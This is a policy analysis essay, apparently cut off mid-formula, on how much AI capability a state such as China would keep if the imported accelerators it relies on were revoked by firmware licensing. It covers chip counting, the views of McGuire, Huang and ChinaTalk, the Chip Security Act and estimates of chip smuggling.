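# How much AI capability a state keeps after losing access to its imported chips

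## Chips, trained models and what revoking a chip means

Modern AI systems run on accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic of AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the leading ones. Few states can produce competitive accelerators, so most import them. Since 2022 the United States has used export controls, which apply at the point of sale, to limit which accelerators China can buy. Researchers have since proposed controlling accelerators after sale, by making them run only while a government keeps renewing their permission. Revocation means withdrawing that permission so that the chip stops or slows down. A governed chip is one with a working mechanism for revocation.

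A state whose imported chips stopped working would still have its trained models, any accelerators it had made itself, any imported ones the revocation missed, and the engineers who know how to use them. How much AI capability the state kept would depend on what the lost chips had been used for.

### What accelerators do for a model

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. Whoever holds the file can copy it and run it on any suitable chip. Training is the computation that produces the weights. The model predicts the next fragment of text (a token), then software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating this over trillions of tokens. Post-training refines the trained model in further, usually shorter rounds, for instance to follow instructions, solve problems by trial and reward, or handle a new language. Inference is running the finished model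 to get answers or actions from it.

A common rule of thumb puts inference at two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and training at six. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, about the size of Meta's Llama 3 70B from 2024, therefore takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion operations to train, or 6.3 × 10²⁴. An answer 1,000 tokens long takes 1.4 × 10¹⁴, so the training run uses as much arithmetic as 45 billion answers. A ministry with a few thousand users would need little computing power for inference by comparison, but a public service with 100 million users, each asking ten questions a day, would use as much arithmetic as the training run in a month and a half.

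To run a model well, a chip needs fast, ample memory as well as fast arithmetic. It must read the model's weights from memory to produce each token, so accelerators carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. Nvidia's H100, the accelerator usually used for comparison, reads about 3.35 terabytes per second from its HBM. At one byte per weight, reading a model's 70 billion weights once takes 21 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. With a single user, the H100's arithmetic units would therefore be idle more than 99 percent of the time. Operators reduce this idle time by processing many users' requests together, so that one read of the weights serves them all, but each open conversation also takes up memory.

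### Counting in H100-equivalents

Analysts who want to add up different accelerators often convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). The conversion uses one figure per chip, its peak number of 8-bit operations per second, which for the H100 is about 1.98 × 10¹⁵:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of that chip ÷ 1.98 × 10¹⁵)

Nvidia designed the H20 for China to fit under American export limits. It reaches 0.296 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so it counts as 0.15 H100e, and 100,000 of them count as 15,000 H100e. That single figure leaves out much of what Nvidia's published specifications show about the chip. The last column uses the 70-billion-weight example again and gives the most tokens per second that one user could get, given how fast the chip reads its memory.

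| Chip | H100e | Memory | Memory speed | Ceiling for one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.0 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 48 tokens/s |
| H200 | 1.0 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 69 tokens/s |
| H20 | 0.15 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 57 tokens/s |

Measured in H100e, a state loses about a seventh as much when it loses an H20 as when it loses an H100. That is roughly right for training but badly wrong for answering a single user, which the H20 does faster than the H100.

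An H100e total also leaves out networking and software, so it is best read as an upper limit on the arithmetic a stock of chips can do. Training spreads one job over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls fast communication between accelerators a key requirement for training state-of-the-art systems. Ten thousand chips spread over fifty sites have the same H100e as ten thousand in one building, but they are far less useful for a large training run. Software matters because engineers tune AI programs to a particular chip design, mostly Nvidia's, and a different design, such as Huawei's Ascend, can fall well short of its rated speed until they have redone that work.

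The total also depends on which chips one counts. A state's onshore stock is every accelerator physically inside it, whether bought legally, smuggled or made at home. Its companies may also rent remote compute, meaning accelerators in other countries used over a network. The foreign government can cut off this access without any special chip by ordering the data centre's owner to close the account.

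### How revocation would work

The best-developed proposal goes by the name of offline licensing. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, set out a minimal version that a chipmaker could deliver through firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip. The licence is a small file containing the identity number of one chip, a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. A regulator signs the file with a secret cryptographic key, and the chip's firmware holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. The cycle then goes like this:

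1. The chip starts up, after a check that the manufacturer signed its firmware.
2. The firmware searches the chip's memory for a licence. The licence must bear this chip's identity number, a valid signature and a serial number higher than any the chip has used before.
3. If it finds none, the chip reports an error and computes nothing.
4. If it finds one, it permanently records the serial number, adds the allowance to a meter and lets the chip work normally.
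5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and the firmware looks for another licence.

A regulator revokes a chip by no longer issuing licences for it. This requires no signal to the chip, so disconnecting the data centre from the internet does not prevent revocation. The scheme is called "offline" because the owner of an isolated data centre can request licences by email and load them by hand.

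Revocation of this kind takes effect only when the chip has used up its licence, so a larger licence means a longer delay. Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, about six days of continuous work at an H100's clock speed. Licences may have to last longer than that, because the most secure place to record used serial numbers is a set of microscopic fuses that cannot be restored once blown, and Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them to spare. If each licence used up one fuse, a chip with a hundred spare fuses and a five-year working life would need licences of about 18 days. Owners might also hoard licences in case the regulator stops issuing them. To prevent this, Petrie proposes making chips prove that they have used up their old licences before they get new ones.

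Petrie's design only turns chips on or off. A government might prefer to slow them instead. Nvidia did something similar for commercial reasons in 2021, when it limited how fast some of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency. Petrie thinks licensing would be simpler to build than the mining limit, because the firmware would not have to detect what kind of job the chip is running.

An owner who could load altered firmware, or an old version from before the licensing rule, would escape the scheme, so it depends on chips that reject both. Petrie infers from Nvidia's documentation that the H100 does, and estimates that a robust version of the scheme would take about six months to develop. He also concedes that without hardware changes a physical attack could work, though attacking thousands of chips would be hard. O'Gara and colleagues want protection against attackers "up to and including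 state-level actors". That is the right standard for a state whose chips have been revoked, since it would have the chips in its own buildings, a strong motive to attack them and plenty of time.

### Checks that leave a chip running

Two other measures often come up alongside revocation but are much weaker. One is withdrawing a chip's certificate of trust. Many recent accelerators hold a secret key for signing reports on their own identity and firmware, and the manufacturer vouches for that key with a certificate. A bank can check the report before sending confidential data to a rented chip. If the manufacturer withdraws the certificate, the check fails and the bank may rent a different chip. The chip still works for anyone who doesn't require the check, and a government running its own models in its own data centre has little reason to require it.

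The other measure is location verification. In the version with the most support, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. This locates the chip to within about 50 miles, according to *The Chip Security Act*, in which the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund defends the American bill of that name. A chip found in the wrong country would keep working, but the supplier would learn where it was and could refuse to sell its owner more chips.

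### What exists in December 2026

The Chip Security Act is about chips' location. In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding the Act's text to the annual defence authorisation bill. The text would give the US Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a reliable way of detecting whether AI data-centre chips sent abroad had been illegally diverted. Signal timing or on-site audits would qualify, so a chip could comply without any new mechanism inside it.

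The June text does not ban kill switches, although the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, writes that it "explicitly forbids" them. The relevant clause provides only that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) A neighbouring clause leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers under export-control law untouched. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* criticised another version of the bill, under which Commerce would have assessed mechanisms that slow a chip down or disable it.

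As of 4 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was about to be added to the defence package but was not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us (*Chip Security Act*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding a group of chip bills to the package, according to a Politico report cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), drawing partly on Bloomberg, reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the act and two other export-control bills. Congress had not yet released the final text.

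Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for American export-control audits. On 30 November Nvidia announced that the software covered more than 100,000 data-centre processors and that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies whose main business is renting out accelerators, to use it. The announcement does not mention stopping a chip, and Nvidia's public position is that its chips should contain no kill switches. No public evidence shows that any government can revoke an accelerator it has let out of the country. Licensing is still, as O'Gara and colleagues treat it, something governments may choose to adopt in future.

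### Four things a state could lose

Suppose governed chips did exist, and a supplier revoked a large share of a state's stock. "AI capability" would then cover four different things.

The state could lose the ability to run its existing models. It would still have the weights, but it would need enough chips, with enough memory, to serve the people and systems that rely on the models. It could lose the ability to adapt those models through post-training, for example to a new dialect or a newly discovered kind of cyberattack. It could also lose the ability to train new models from scratch, which takes many well-connected chips at once. At 40 percent of peak speed, 10,000 H100s would train the 70-billion-weight model in about nine days, while 100 would need two and a half years. Finally, the state could fall behind its rivals, which depends as much on their actions as on the capability it keeps.

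These losses need not be proportional to the loss of chips. Consider a hypothetical state with 1,000,000 H100e, of which 300,000 run models and 700,000 train and adapt them. Revocation stops 600,000. If the government prioritizes running models and the remaining chips are suited to it, every service continues and 100,000 H100e are left for training and adapting. The state loses 60 percent of its computing power, but it keeps all of its capability to run models and loses 86 percent of its capability to train and adapt them.

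A state's ability to keep pace with the largest training runs is harder to protect, because those runs keep growing. O'Gara and colleagues report that the computing power used in the largest runs has grown more than fourfold a year over the past decade. If that rate held, a state that took two years to rebuild its old computing power would regain its training capability but still fall behind, because the largest runs would have grown more than sixteenfold since it lost its chips.

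A state absorbs the loss if it keeps the AI uses it values running and restores its other AI capabilities before the shortfall changes its conduct or its standing. Keeping those uses running mostly means running models, plus adapting them where a use goes stale without updates. A state's conduct changes when it gives the supplier a concession it would otherwise have refused, or drops a plan it would otherwise have carried out. Its standing changes when rivals gain a lead it cannot win back. The time a state has to restore its other capabilities varies. A government that wants AI for its hospitals and tax offices could wait out a shortage that would last too long for one trying to build the world's best models.

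## Three views of what a state would lose

Most of the arguments relevant to what a state would lose come from discussions of other questions, usually whether American export controls hold back Chinese AI, so they need adjusting before they apply to revocation. Export controls stop a state from buying more chips, but it keeps the ones it has and can smuggle in more. Revocation would stop governed chips already in use, including smuggled ones, which would need licences too. It would not affect ungoverned chips.

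One view is that the loss would be severe, another is that the state would absorb it, and a third is that chips already matter less than the trained models a state holds.

### A severe loss

Chris McGuire wrote *China's AI Chip Deficit* in December 2025 for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, to argue against a plan to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China. He judged that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, and that its one weakness is computing power.

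The rest of the argument is that the best models need more computing power to train every year, and running them at scale also takes a great deal. China's factories cannot make chips that are powerful enough or numerous enough to supply it, because the United States and its allies do not sell them the most advanced chipmaking machines. China also cannot make up for weaker chips by producing more of them. McGuire calculated that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips by 2027, they would add up to less than half of Nvidia's yearly output of computing power. Meanwhile, Chinese demand is growing faster than Chinese supply. If all this is right, a state that lost its imported chips would lose work that its domestic chips could not take over.

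One of these steps is more relevant to export controls than to revocation. Nvidia's worldwide output is a good benchmark for how far China trails the United States, but a revocation would take away only some of the chips China uses. Replacing those would be easier for Huawei than matching Nvidia's worldwide output.

In *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee, David Feith (2026) called computing power the likely "decisive factor" in the contest with China. He said that training larger models, running more experiments and deploying more powerful systems all depend on it. Laboratories experiment with new designs and training methods in many small runs before they commit to a large one. With fewer chips they can try fewer ideas, so a state that lost its chips could not count on better algorithms to make up the difference.

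Feith also points out that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have named the shortage of advanced chips as their main constraint. A measure from November 2026 helps test this point because it resembles revocation more than most export controls do. The US Commerce Department ruled that data centres outside the United States would need a licence to provide Chinese customers with significant computing power, which threatened remote compute that Chinese companies were already renting. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent warned a future generation of its Hunyuan model could take longer to develop. "It sets everyone back in China," its president, Martin Lau, told investors, whom he had little reason to alarm. But Tencent did not warn that it would lose the use of its existing models.

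### A loss the state would absorb

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thinks China has far more to fall back on, and gave his reasons in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He was defending chip sales to China, in which Nvidia has a financial interest, as ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) notes. Much of what he said would also apply to revocation, though he was not discussing it.

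Huang argued that a country with weaker chips can join more of them together, because AI is "a parallel computing problem" whose arithmetic divides into pieces that many chips can work on at once. Those chips would use more electricity for the same work, but Huang believes China has electricity to spare and empty data centres already connected to power. Optical links would join the chips into one machine, much as Nvidia joins 72 of its own. He added that laboratories had trained most of today's models on Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and that the chips China can make are "essentially Hopper". That last claim overstates China's chips, because according to McGuire the last chip Nvidia made with the same class of manufacturing technology was the A100 of 2020, which came before Hopper.

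Huang also expects Chinese researchers to redesign models so that they need less computing. He says chips improve by about 25 percent a year, while better algorithms can bring a tenfold gain. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes a similar case and cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose highly competitive model cost far less than its American rivals' models. The article credits better memory management and synthetic data (training material generated by software), but accepts that export controls limit Chinese companies' computing power.

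Chatham House also argues that countries increasingly benefit from AI by spreading smaller models through society, not just by building the best model first. This applies fully to a state whose chips have stopped, since smaller models run on fewer and weaker chips. Its argument that smuggling undermines export controls applies less to revocation, because a governed chip would stop working wherever it ended up.

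Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways a laboratory short of chips can stretch its computing power: finding better algorithms and data faster than richer laboratories do, copying their innovations, and using their models, for example to generate training data. The last two require a stronger laboratory to go first, so they could help a state stay close behind the leaders after a revocation, but not overtake them.

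The last part of the case is that the threat of a cut-off speeds up replacement. Daniel Castro is one of the few writers to have addressed revocation directly. In *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, published by the Center for Data Innovation in March 2024, he objected to offline licensing because foreign customers would worry that Washington could shut down their computers, making American chips less competitive. He also doubted that export controls would hold China back, since it already had a stock of chips and was quickly turning to its own suppliers. An existing stock protects less against revocation than against export controls, because it helps only if its chips have no revocation mechanism.

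Castro's point about suppliers is more convincing. Miles Kellerman wrote in *This Chip will Self-Destruct* (2025) that any coercive power the United States gained over chips would "naturally dissipate" if China succeeded in building its own alternatives. By this reasoning, a supplier that makes its chips revocable gives its customers a reason to switch suppliers, and it can't cut off those who have already switched. The analysts whom Kok and colleagues interviewed similarly expected the November rules to turn home-grown chips from a back-up plan into a priority for Chinese firms.

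Feith rejects the idea that controls create Chinese self-reliance. He told the senators that China came to dominate or supply itself in solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles and drones without comparable American controls, and that selling it more chips would only subsidize its efforts. His examples show that China can build an industry without a foreign threat, but not whether a threat would make it build faster. A government that believed its chips might stop working next month would surely have a stronger motive than one that only could not buy more. How much that motive helped would depend on how much warning the state had. It could have replacements running before the revocation if it had several years' notice, but with no notice it would have only the factories and chips it had on the day.

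Huang himself gave one of the better arguments that recovery would not be easy. To explain why Nvidia should keep selling to China, he told Patel that computing ecosystems "are hard to replace" because switching takes an enormous amount of time and energy. A state whose programs all ran on Nvidia's chips would have to switch immediately after a revocation, when delay would harm it most. Patel thought Huang was exaggerating and noted that Anthropic already runs its models on three kinds of accelerator. Huang replied that this had taken a lot of work.

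### Many weak chips against a few strong ones

Patel also asked Huang whether China could make enough chips to join together, and whether their slower memory would hold them back. Huang answered that the Chinese would use twice as many chips. A week later, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, published a fuller reply to Huang, *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, which compares two imaginary countries with equal computing power on paper.

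| | Nvidiana | Huaweiopolis |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing power | 2 million H100e | 2 million H100e |
| Most advanced chips | 300,000, in a handful of data centres | 50,000, scattered over several clusters |
| Middle tier | 600,000 | 450,000, with slower memory and links |
| Older and weaker chips | 650,000 | about 6.5 million |
| All chips | 1.55 million | about 7 million |

ChinaTalk concludes that Nvidiana could train and serve the next generation of leading models and that Huaweiopolis could not, however many more chips it added. It gives three reasons. The newest chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which roughly doubles their speed with little loss of accuracy, and a total counted in 8-bit operations doesn't include this gain. The newest chips also have faster memory. Links between chips are much slower than the memory beside each chip, so when work is spread over more chips,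 they spend more time waiting to exchange results.

The slow links are the best reason, at least for training. Suppose each step of a training run takes ten seconds of arithmetic in either country, followed by an exchange of results that takes one second over Nvidiana's links and ten over Huaweiopolis's. A step then takes 11 seconds in Nvidiana and 20 in Huaweiopolis. If Huaweiopolis doubles its chips, the arithmetic takes five seconds but the exchange still takes about ten, so a step takes about 15. With four times its original chips, a step takes about 12.5 seconds, which is still slower than in Nvidiana.

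Huang answers that Huawei is a networking company and can build fast links. ChinaTalk objects, correctly, that no link outside a chip can match the chip's own memory. But the links only have to be fast enough that exchanging data takes up a small part of each step, and Nvidia's clusters depend on links too.

The memory argument is weaker. The H20, which ChinaTalk puts among Huaweiopolis's weak chips, is weak only in arithmetic. Its memory speed is 4.0 terabytes per second. Suppose Nvidiana's best 300,000 chips are Blackwells (the generation after Hopper), which read 8 terabytes per second, and its next 600,000 are H100s. About 1.1 million H20s, a sixth of the number of chips in Huaweiopolis's bottom tier, would match the combined memory speed of those 900,000. A country with that many H20s could serve existing models to many people even if it could not train the next ones. ChinaTalk grants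 that total computing power matters for spreading AI across an economy.

A state whose chips had been revoked could be much worse off than Huaweiopolis. The thought experiment holds the two totals equal, whereas revocation would shrink the state's total. H20s are also imported, so if every Nvidia chip in Huaweiopolis were governed, revocation would leave it with only its Huawei chips and some general-purpose hardware. Joining these weaker chips together would help only if enough of them remained.

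### Models that nobody can take back

After a revocation the state would still hold the weights of its models. In *The Closing Window*, on whether governments could still restrain AI development worldwide if they decided to, Peter Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explains why nobody could reliably take those weights away. The weights of the largest open models are easy to copy because they take up only about one terabyte. Training also leaves copies on many chips, and no known method can prove that a developer has deleted every one. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 accelerators, but running it takes only a few. One terabyte would fit in the memory of eight H200s.

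Adapting a model also takes little computing power. Fine-tuning, a common kind of post-training, typically takes less than 1 percent of what the original training run used, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to control AI through its chips.

Many harmful uses need very little computing power. In *Small models, big threats* (RAND, 2026), Prateek Puri compared benchmark results for more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed for a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year. He then broke real cases of disinformation, targeted email fraud, voice cloning and faked images into tasks, and measured the computing power a small model would need to repeat each campaign. Ten V100s, an Nvidia chip several generations old, would be enough for any of them. Puri assumed that models with fewer than 30 billion weights could do the work well enough,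 which he admits nobody has fully proved.

These findings suggest that revoking access to chips would come too late to prevent the misuse a supplier may fear most. The state would keep models it could run on a few chips and adapt on not many more, and it could use them for fraud, propaganda or perhaps cyberattacks. Barnett still wants governments to track chips closely and require new ones to prove their location in order to work, because controlling chips would be much less useful once a dangerous model existed.

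Puri also measured some ordinary uses of AI, including recognizing objects for self-driving cars, predicting protein structures and transcribing customer-service calls. All of them needed more computing power than any of the harmful campaigns. A state left with a few chips might therefore still be able to run a propaganda campaign but lose services that its hospitals and businesses relied on.

Scale also matters for some dangerous uses. Puri concedes that more computing power makes the threats from automated drone swarms and mass surveillance more severe. Patel similarly told Huang that a million AI hackers would be far more dangerous than a thousand. Even a single copy of a model can benefit from more chips, since many recent models give better answers when they spend longer computing them. Barnett allows that reaching dangerous capabilities this way might require large clusters.

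A simpler limit is that a state can keep using only the models whose weights it has. If its ministries use an American company's model over the internet, they have no copy of the weights and would lose the model if the company closed their accounts.

Over a longer period, cheaper AI might let the state catch up. MIT IDE (2026), a research group on the digital economy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects this because each additional dollar spent on training brings a smaller improvement, so "meek" models, trained with modest resources, gradually approach the best ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, describes two opposing effects. As training becomes more efficient, more groups can reach any given level of performance (the access effect), but everyone can also get more performance from the computing power they already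 have (the performance effect). Heim and Pilz add in a summary of the research, *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, that the performance effect helps the biggest investors in computing power keep their lead.

Suppose a revocation leaves a state with a ninth of its rival's computing power. Suppose also that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year, the slow end of the range Barnett reports. After two years the state can train the model its rival could train at the start. But the rival has the same algorithms by then, and can still put nine times as much computing into its newest model. MIT IDE's reasoning implies that this ninefold advantage would matter less over time. It would still matter a great deal if the extra computing were enough to produce an important new ability.

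### Where the views part

McGuire and Barnett could both be right about the same state, because it could lose the ability to train leading models but still be able to run its old ones. The remaining disagreements concern five questions.

| Question | Severe loss | Loss absorbed | Models matter more |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much can revocation reach? | Most of the best training chips | Too little to cripple the state | Less than everything, so a few chips survive |
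| What do existing models need? | Many chips, because a whole economy uses them | Less every year | A few chips for each copy |
| How well do domestic chips substitute? | Poorly, above all for training | Well enough in large numbers | Well enough to run models |
| How fast can the state make good the loss? | More slowly than demand grows | Faster once it feels threatened | It can carry on meanwhile |
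| What is the standard of comparison? | Rivals | The state's own needs | What the state can still do, especially harm |

Evidence about chips and factories can largely answer the first four questions, but not which standard of comparison to use. Two people could agree on every fact about a state's chips and still disagree about how much it had lost.

Much of Huang's interview with Patel was about this. Huang asked how much computing power China needed for the abilities that worried Patel, and said it had already passed that threshold. If he is right, a state that stays above the threshold after a revocation has lost little of importance. Patel replied that there was no threshold and that any additional computing power helped, which would mean that a state loses some capability with every revoked chip. But Huang also cares about relative position. In December, he told the Senate Banking Committee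 that the United States should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

How much it matters if a country falls behind others in AI depends partly on how fast AI is improving. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) argued that strict export controls made sense only if superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at all intellectual tasks, was close. In that case, a delay of a few years could give the leader a permanent advantage. In Brookings' view, though, progress had levelled off, so a country that fell behind would get much the same technology a little later.

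That judgement now looks wrong. In April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. As Patel pointed out to Huang, Anthropic could hold the model back while American companies repaired their software, because no Chinese laboratory had reached the same level first. A state without a comparable model could keep running all its old models as well as before and still become newly exposed to attack.

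## How much of a state's computing power revocation could reach

Revocation can stop only imported chips, so its reach depends on how much of a state's computing power comes from them. The fullest public count for China is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (early 2026), in which analyst Aqib Zakaria tried to add up every accelerator that Chinese companies had bought, smuggled, made or rented.

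| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Remote | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The first three rows make up China's onshore stock, about 1.8 million H100e. Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, instead estimated how much computing power China would need to train and serve its models. The two compared results only after they had finished, and their totals nearly matched. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is confident of the figure only to within an order of magnitude.

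A reader of the article pointed to another possible check, a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (one petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second). That equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's onshore figure, if it is for 16-bit operations, but only 800,000 if it is for 8-bit operations, which an H100 performs twice as fast.

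### Chips bought legally and chips made in China

The chips China could buy legally changed with American export rules. Until October 2022 its companies could buy Nvidia's A100. For the next year they bought the A800 and H800, which Nvidia built with slower links between chips to comply with the first limits. After the United States tightened those limits, Nvidia designed the H20 and sold it until April 2025. Zakaria took the sales figures mostly from the research group Epoch AI, and is more confident in this row than in any other because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue.

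About 1.5 million of the roughly 2 million chips that China bought legally are H20s, but they provide only 224,000 of the 460,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) in that total. Measured by memory speed, which matters more for inference, the H20s would equal about 1.8 million H100s.

Huawei made more than three quarters of the domestic computing power. Its roughly 600,000 Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the stronger 910C together provide 700,000 H100e. Alibaba's chip division T-Head is next with 70,500 H100e, then Cambricon with 44,000 and many smaller firms. The H100e figures use rated speeds. No foreign government can revoke any of these chips, although Huawei has relied on foreign parts to build its own.

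The count is now almost a year old. Zakaria left out Nvidia H200 orders still awaiting approval and did not subtract burned-out chips. He compared his total with the roughly 20 million H100e that leading chip designers had sold worldwide, which would put China's share at about 14 percent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share at just over 5 percent, but it leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and every Chinese brand except Huawei.

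### Estimating what smugglers brought in

For 2024, Zakaria used an earlier estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that 140,000 chips were smuggled. He counted each chip as one H100e, which slightly overstates their computing power because CNAS had assumed that about a third were older A100s. For 2025 he ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input many thousands of times and records the spread of results. The median was 240,000 H100e before American prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with a huge diversion scheme, and that single case raised it by 30 percent, to 312,000.

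Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gave a higher estimate of 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch reasoned that every smuggled chip must leave a legitimate supply chain and then be sold to a buyer in China, so it estimated the flow separately at each end.

At the supply end, its researchers listed every publicly alleged case from 2024 and 2025 in which chips had gone missing or left for China. The list comes to about 282,000 H100e, and two cases make up nearly 90 percent of it:

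- **Supermicro.** Prosecutors accuse the employees of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a front company that passed them on through brokers. Epoch values these at about 141,000 H100e. The indictment says outright only that $510 million of servers reached China, but it also says that most of the front company's orders went there, so Epoch assumed that at least half did.
- **Megaspeed.** Bloomberg reported that this Singapore cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's inventory of its sites found equipment equal to about 86,000. The missing 50,000 would be worth about 111,000 H100e. Epoch allowed for the possibility that none of them had gone to China.

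Epoch then corrected for allegations that were false or exaggerated and for smuggling that nobody had detected. A rough version of the calculation starts with three quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all of the smaller cases, which gives about 190,000 H100e. Epoch's central assumption is that 80 percent of what the reports allege is accurate, which leaves about 150,000. It also assumes that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of all smuggling, which raises the total to about 600,000. Epoch's full simulation gives 530,000. The rough total would be 190,000 if the detection rate were 80 percent and 1.5 million if it were 10 percent. Almost all of the uncertainty therefore comes from the detection rate, which nobody can observe. Epoch based its estimate of that rate partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

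To estimate the number of smuggled chips from the buyers' end, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sold. For 2024, it assumed that there were between 38 and 150 dealers and that each sold about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It raised the upper limit for the months in 2025 when the US had banned the H20 and one dealer reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips. It then added about a fifth to cover buyers who had arranged their own smuggling. The median estimate was 700,000 H100e.

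Epoch gave more weight to the supply-side figure because indictments specify quantities, yet its combined median of 660,000 is closer to the other, higher figure. Epoch attributes this to averaging two distributions that each have a long tail of very large values. The median is best read as "several hundred thousand". The agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk and Epoch both built on the CNAS work, and some of the same chips probably appear in both of the figures Epoch combined.

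The two estimates are fairly close in number of chips, at 378,000 for ChinaTalk and 466,000 for Epoch. The gap is wider in H100e because Epoch assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each equivalent to around 2.5 H100s.

### What the Megaspeed disclosures add

Journalists and Congress have learned much more about Megaspeed since Epoch published its estimate in April. The Information's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang* makes the largest claim: that the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to him, helped bring about shipments of at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion*, The Information found that she had helped move 240,000 banned chips into China, mostly H100s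 and H200s. The two figures are consistent, since they imply a price of about $31,000 a chip, and the H100s in two of Epoch's smaller cases cost $25,000 each.

If the claim is right, one network smuggled more than twice what Epoch had counted as missing from Megaspeed. Adding half of the Supermicro chips would already bring the total to about 310,000 H100e, above the low end of Epoch's range. But some of the 240,000 may have moved in 2026 or may also be counted in other cases on Epoch's list.

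Other reporters have confirmed much less. A New York Times investigation, published in The Straits Times as *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026), traced nearly 400 servers to data centres in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be about 3,200 chips, or half a percent of Epoch's median. *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Reuters reviewed internal Megaspeed records of $13.3 billion in contracts. But that total counts overlapping deals and amendments, and Reuters found no evidence in the records that hardware had reached China.

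Huang's account changed within three days. On 1 December he told House investigators in writing that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. His statement for the Senate on 3 December said only that he "did not believe" it was doing so. Hanson (2026) sets out the change line by line in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*. At the hearing, Huang said he believed that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He did not say how many. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that, according to the House committee's Republican majority, Huang did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed.

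The testimony confirms that smuggling happens, which few analysts doubted, but it doesn't establish how much. The Information's figure is a reason to discount the lowest estimates, but a weaker reason to go above 660,000, because Epoch had already assumed that about three quarters of all smuggling was hidden, and a newly exposed network may be part of that hidden share.

### The share of the onshore stock

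With these figures, one formula gives the reach of a revocation:

share of onshore stock lost = g × I ÷ (I + D)

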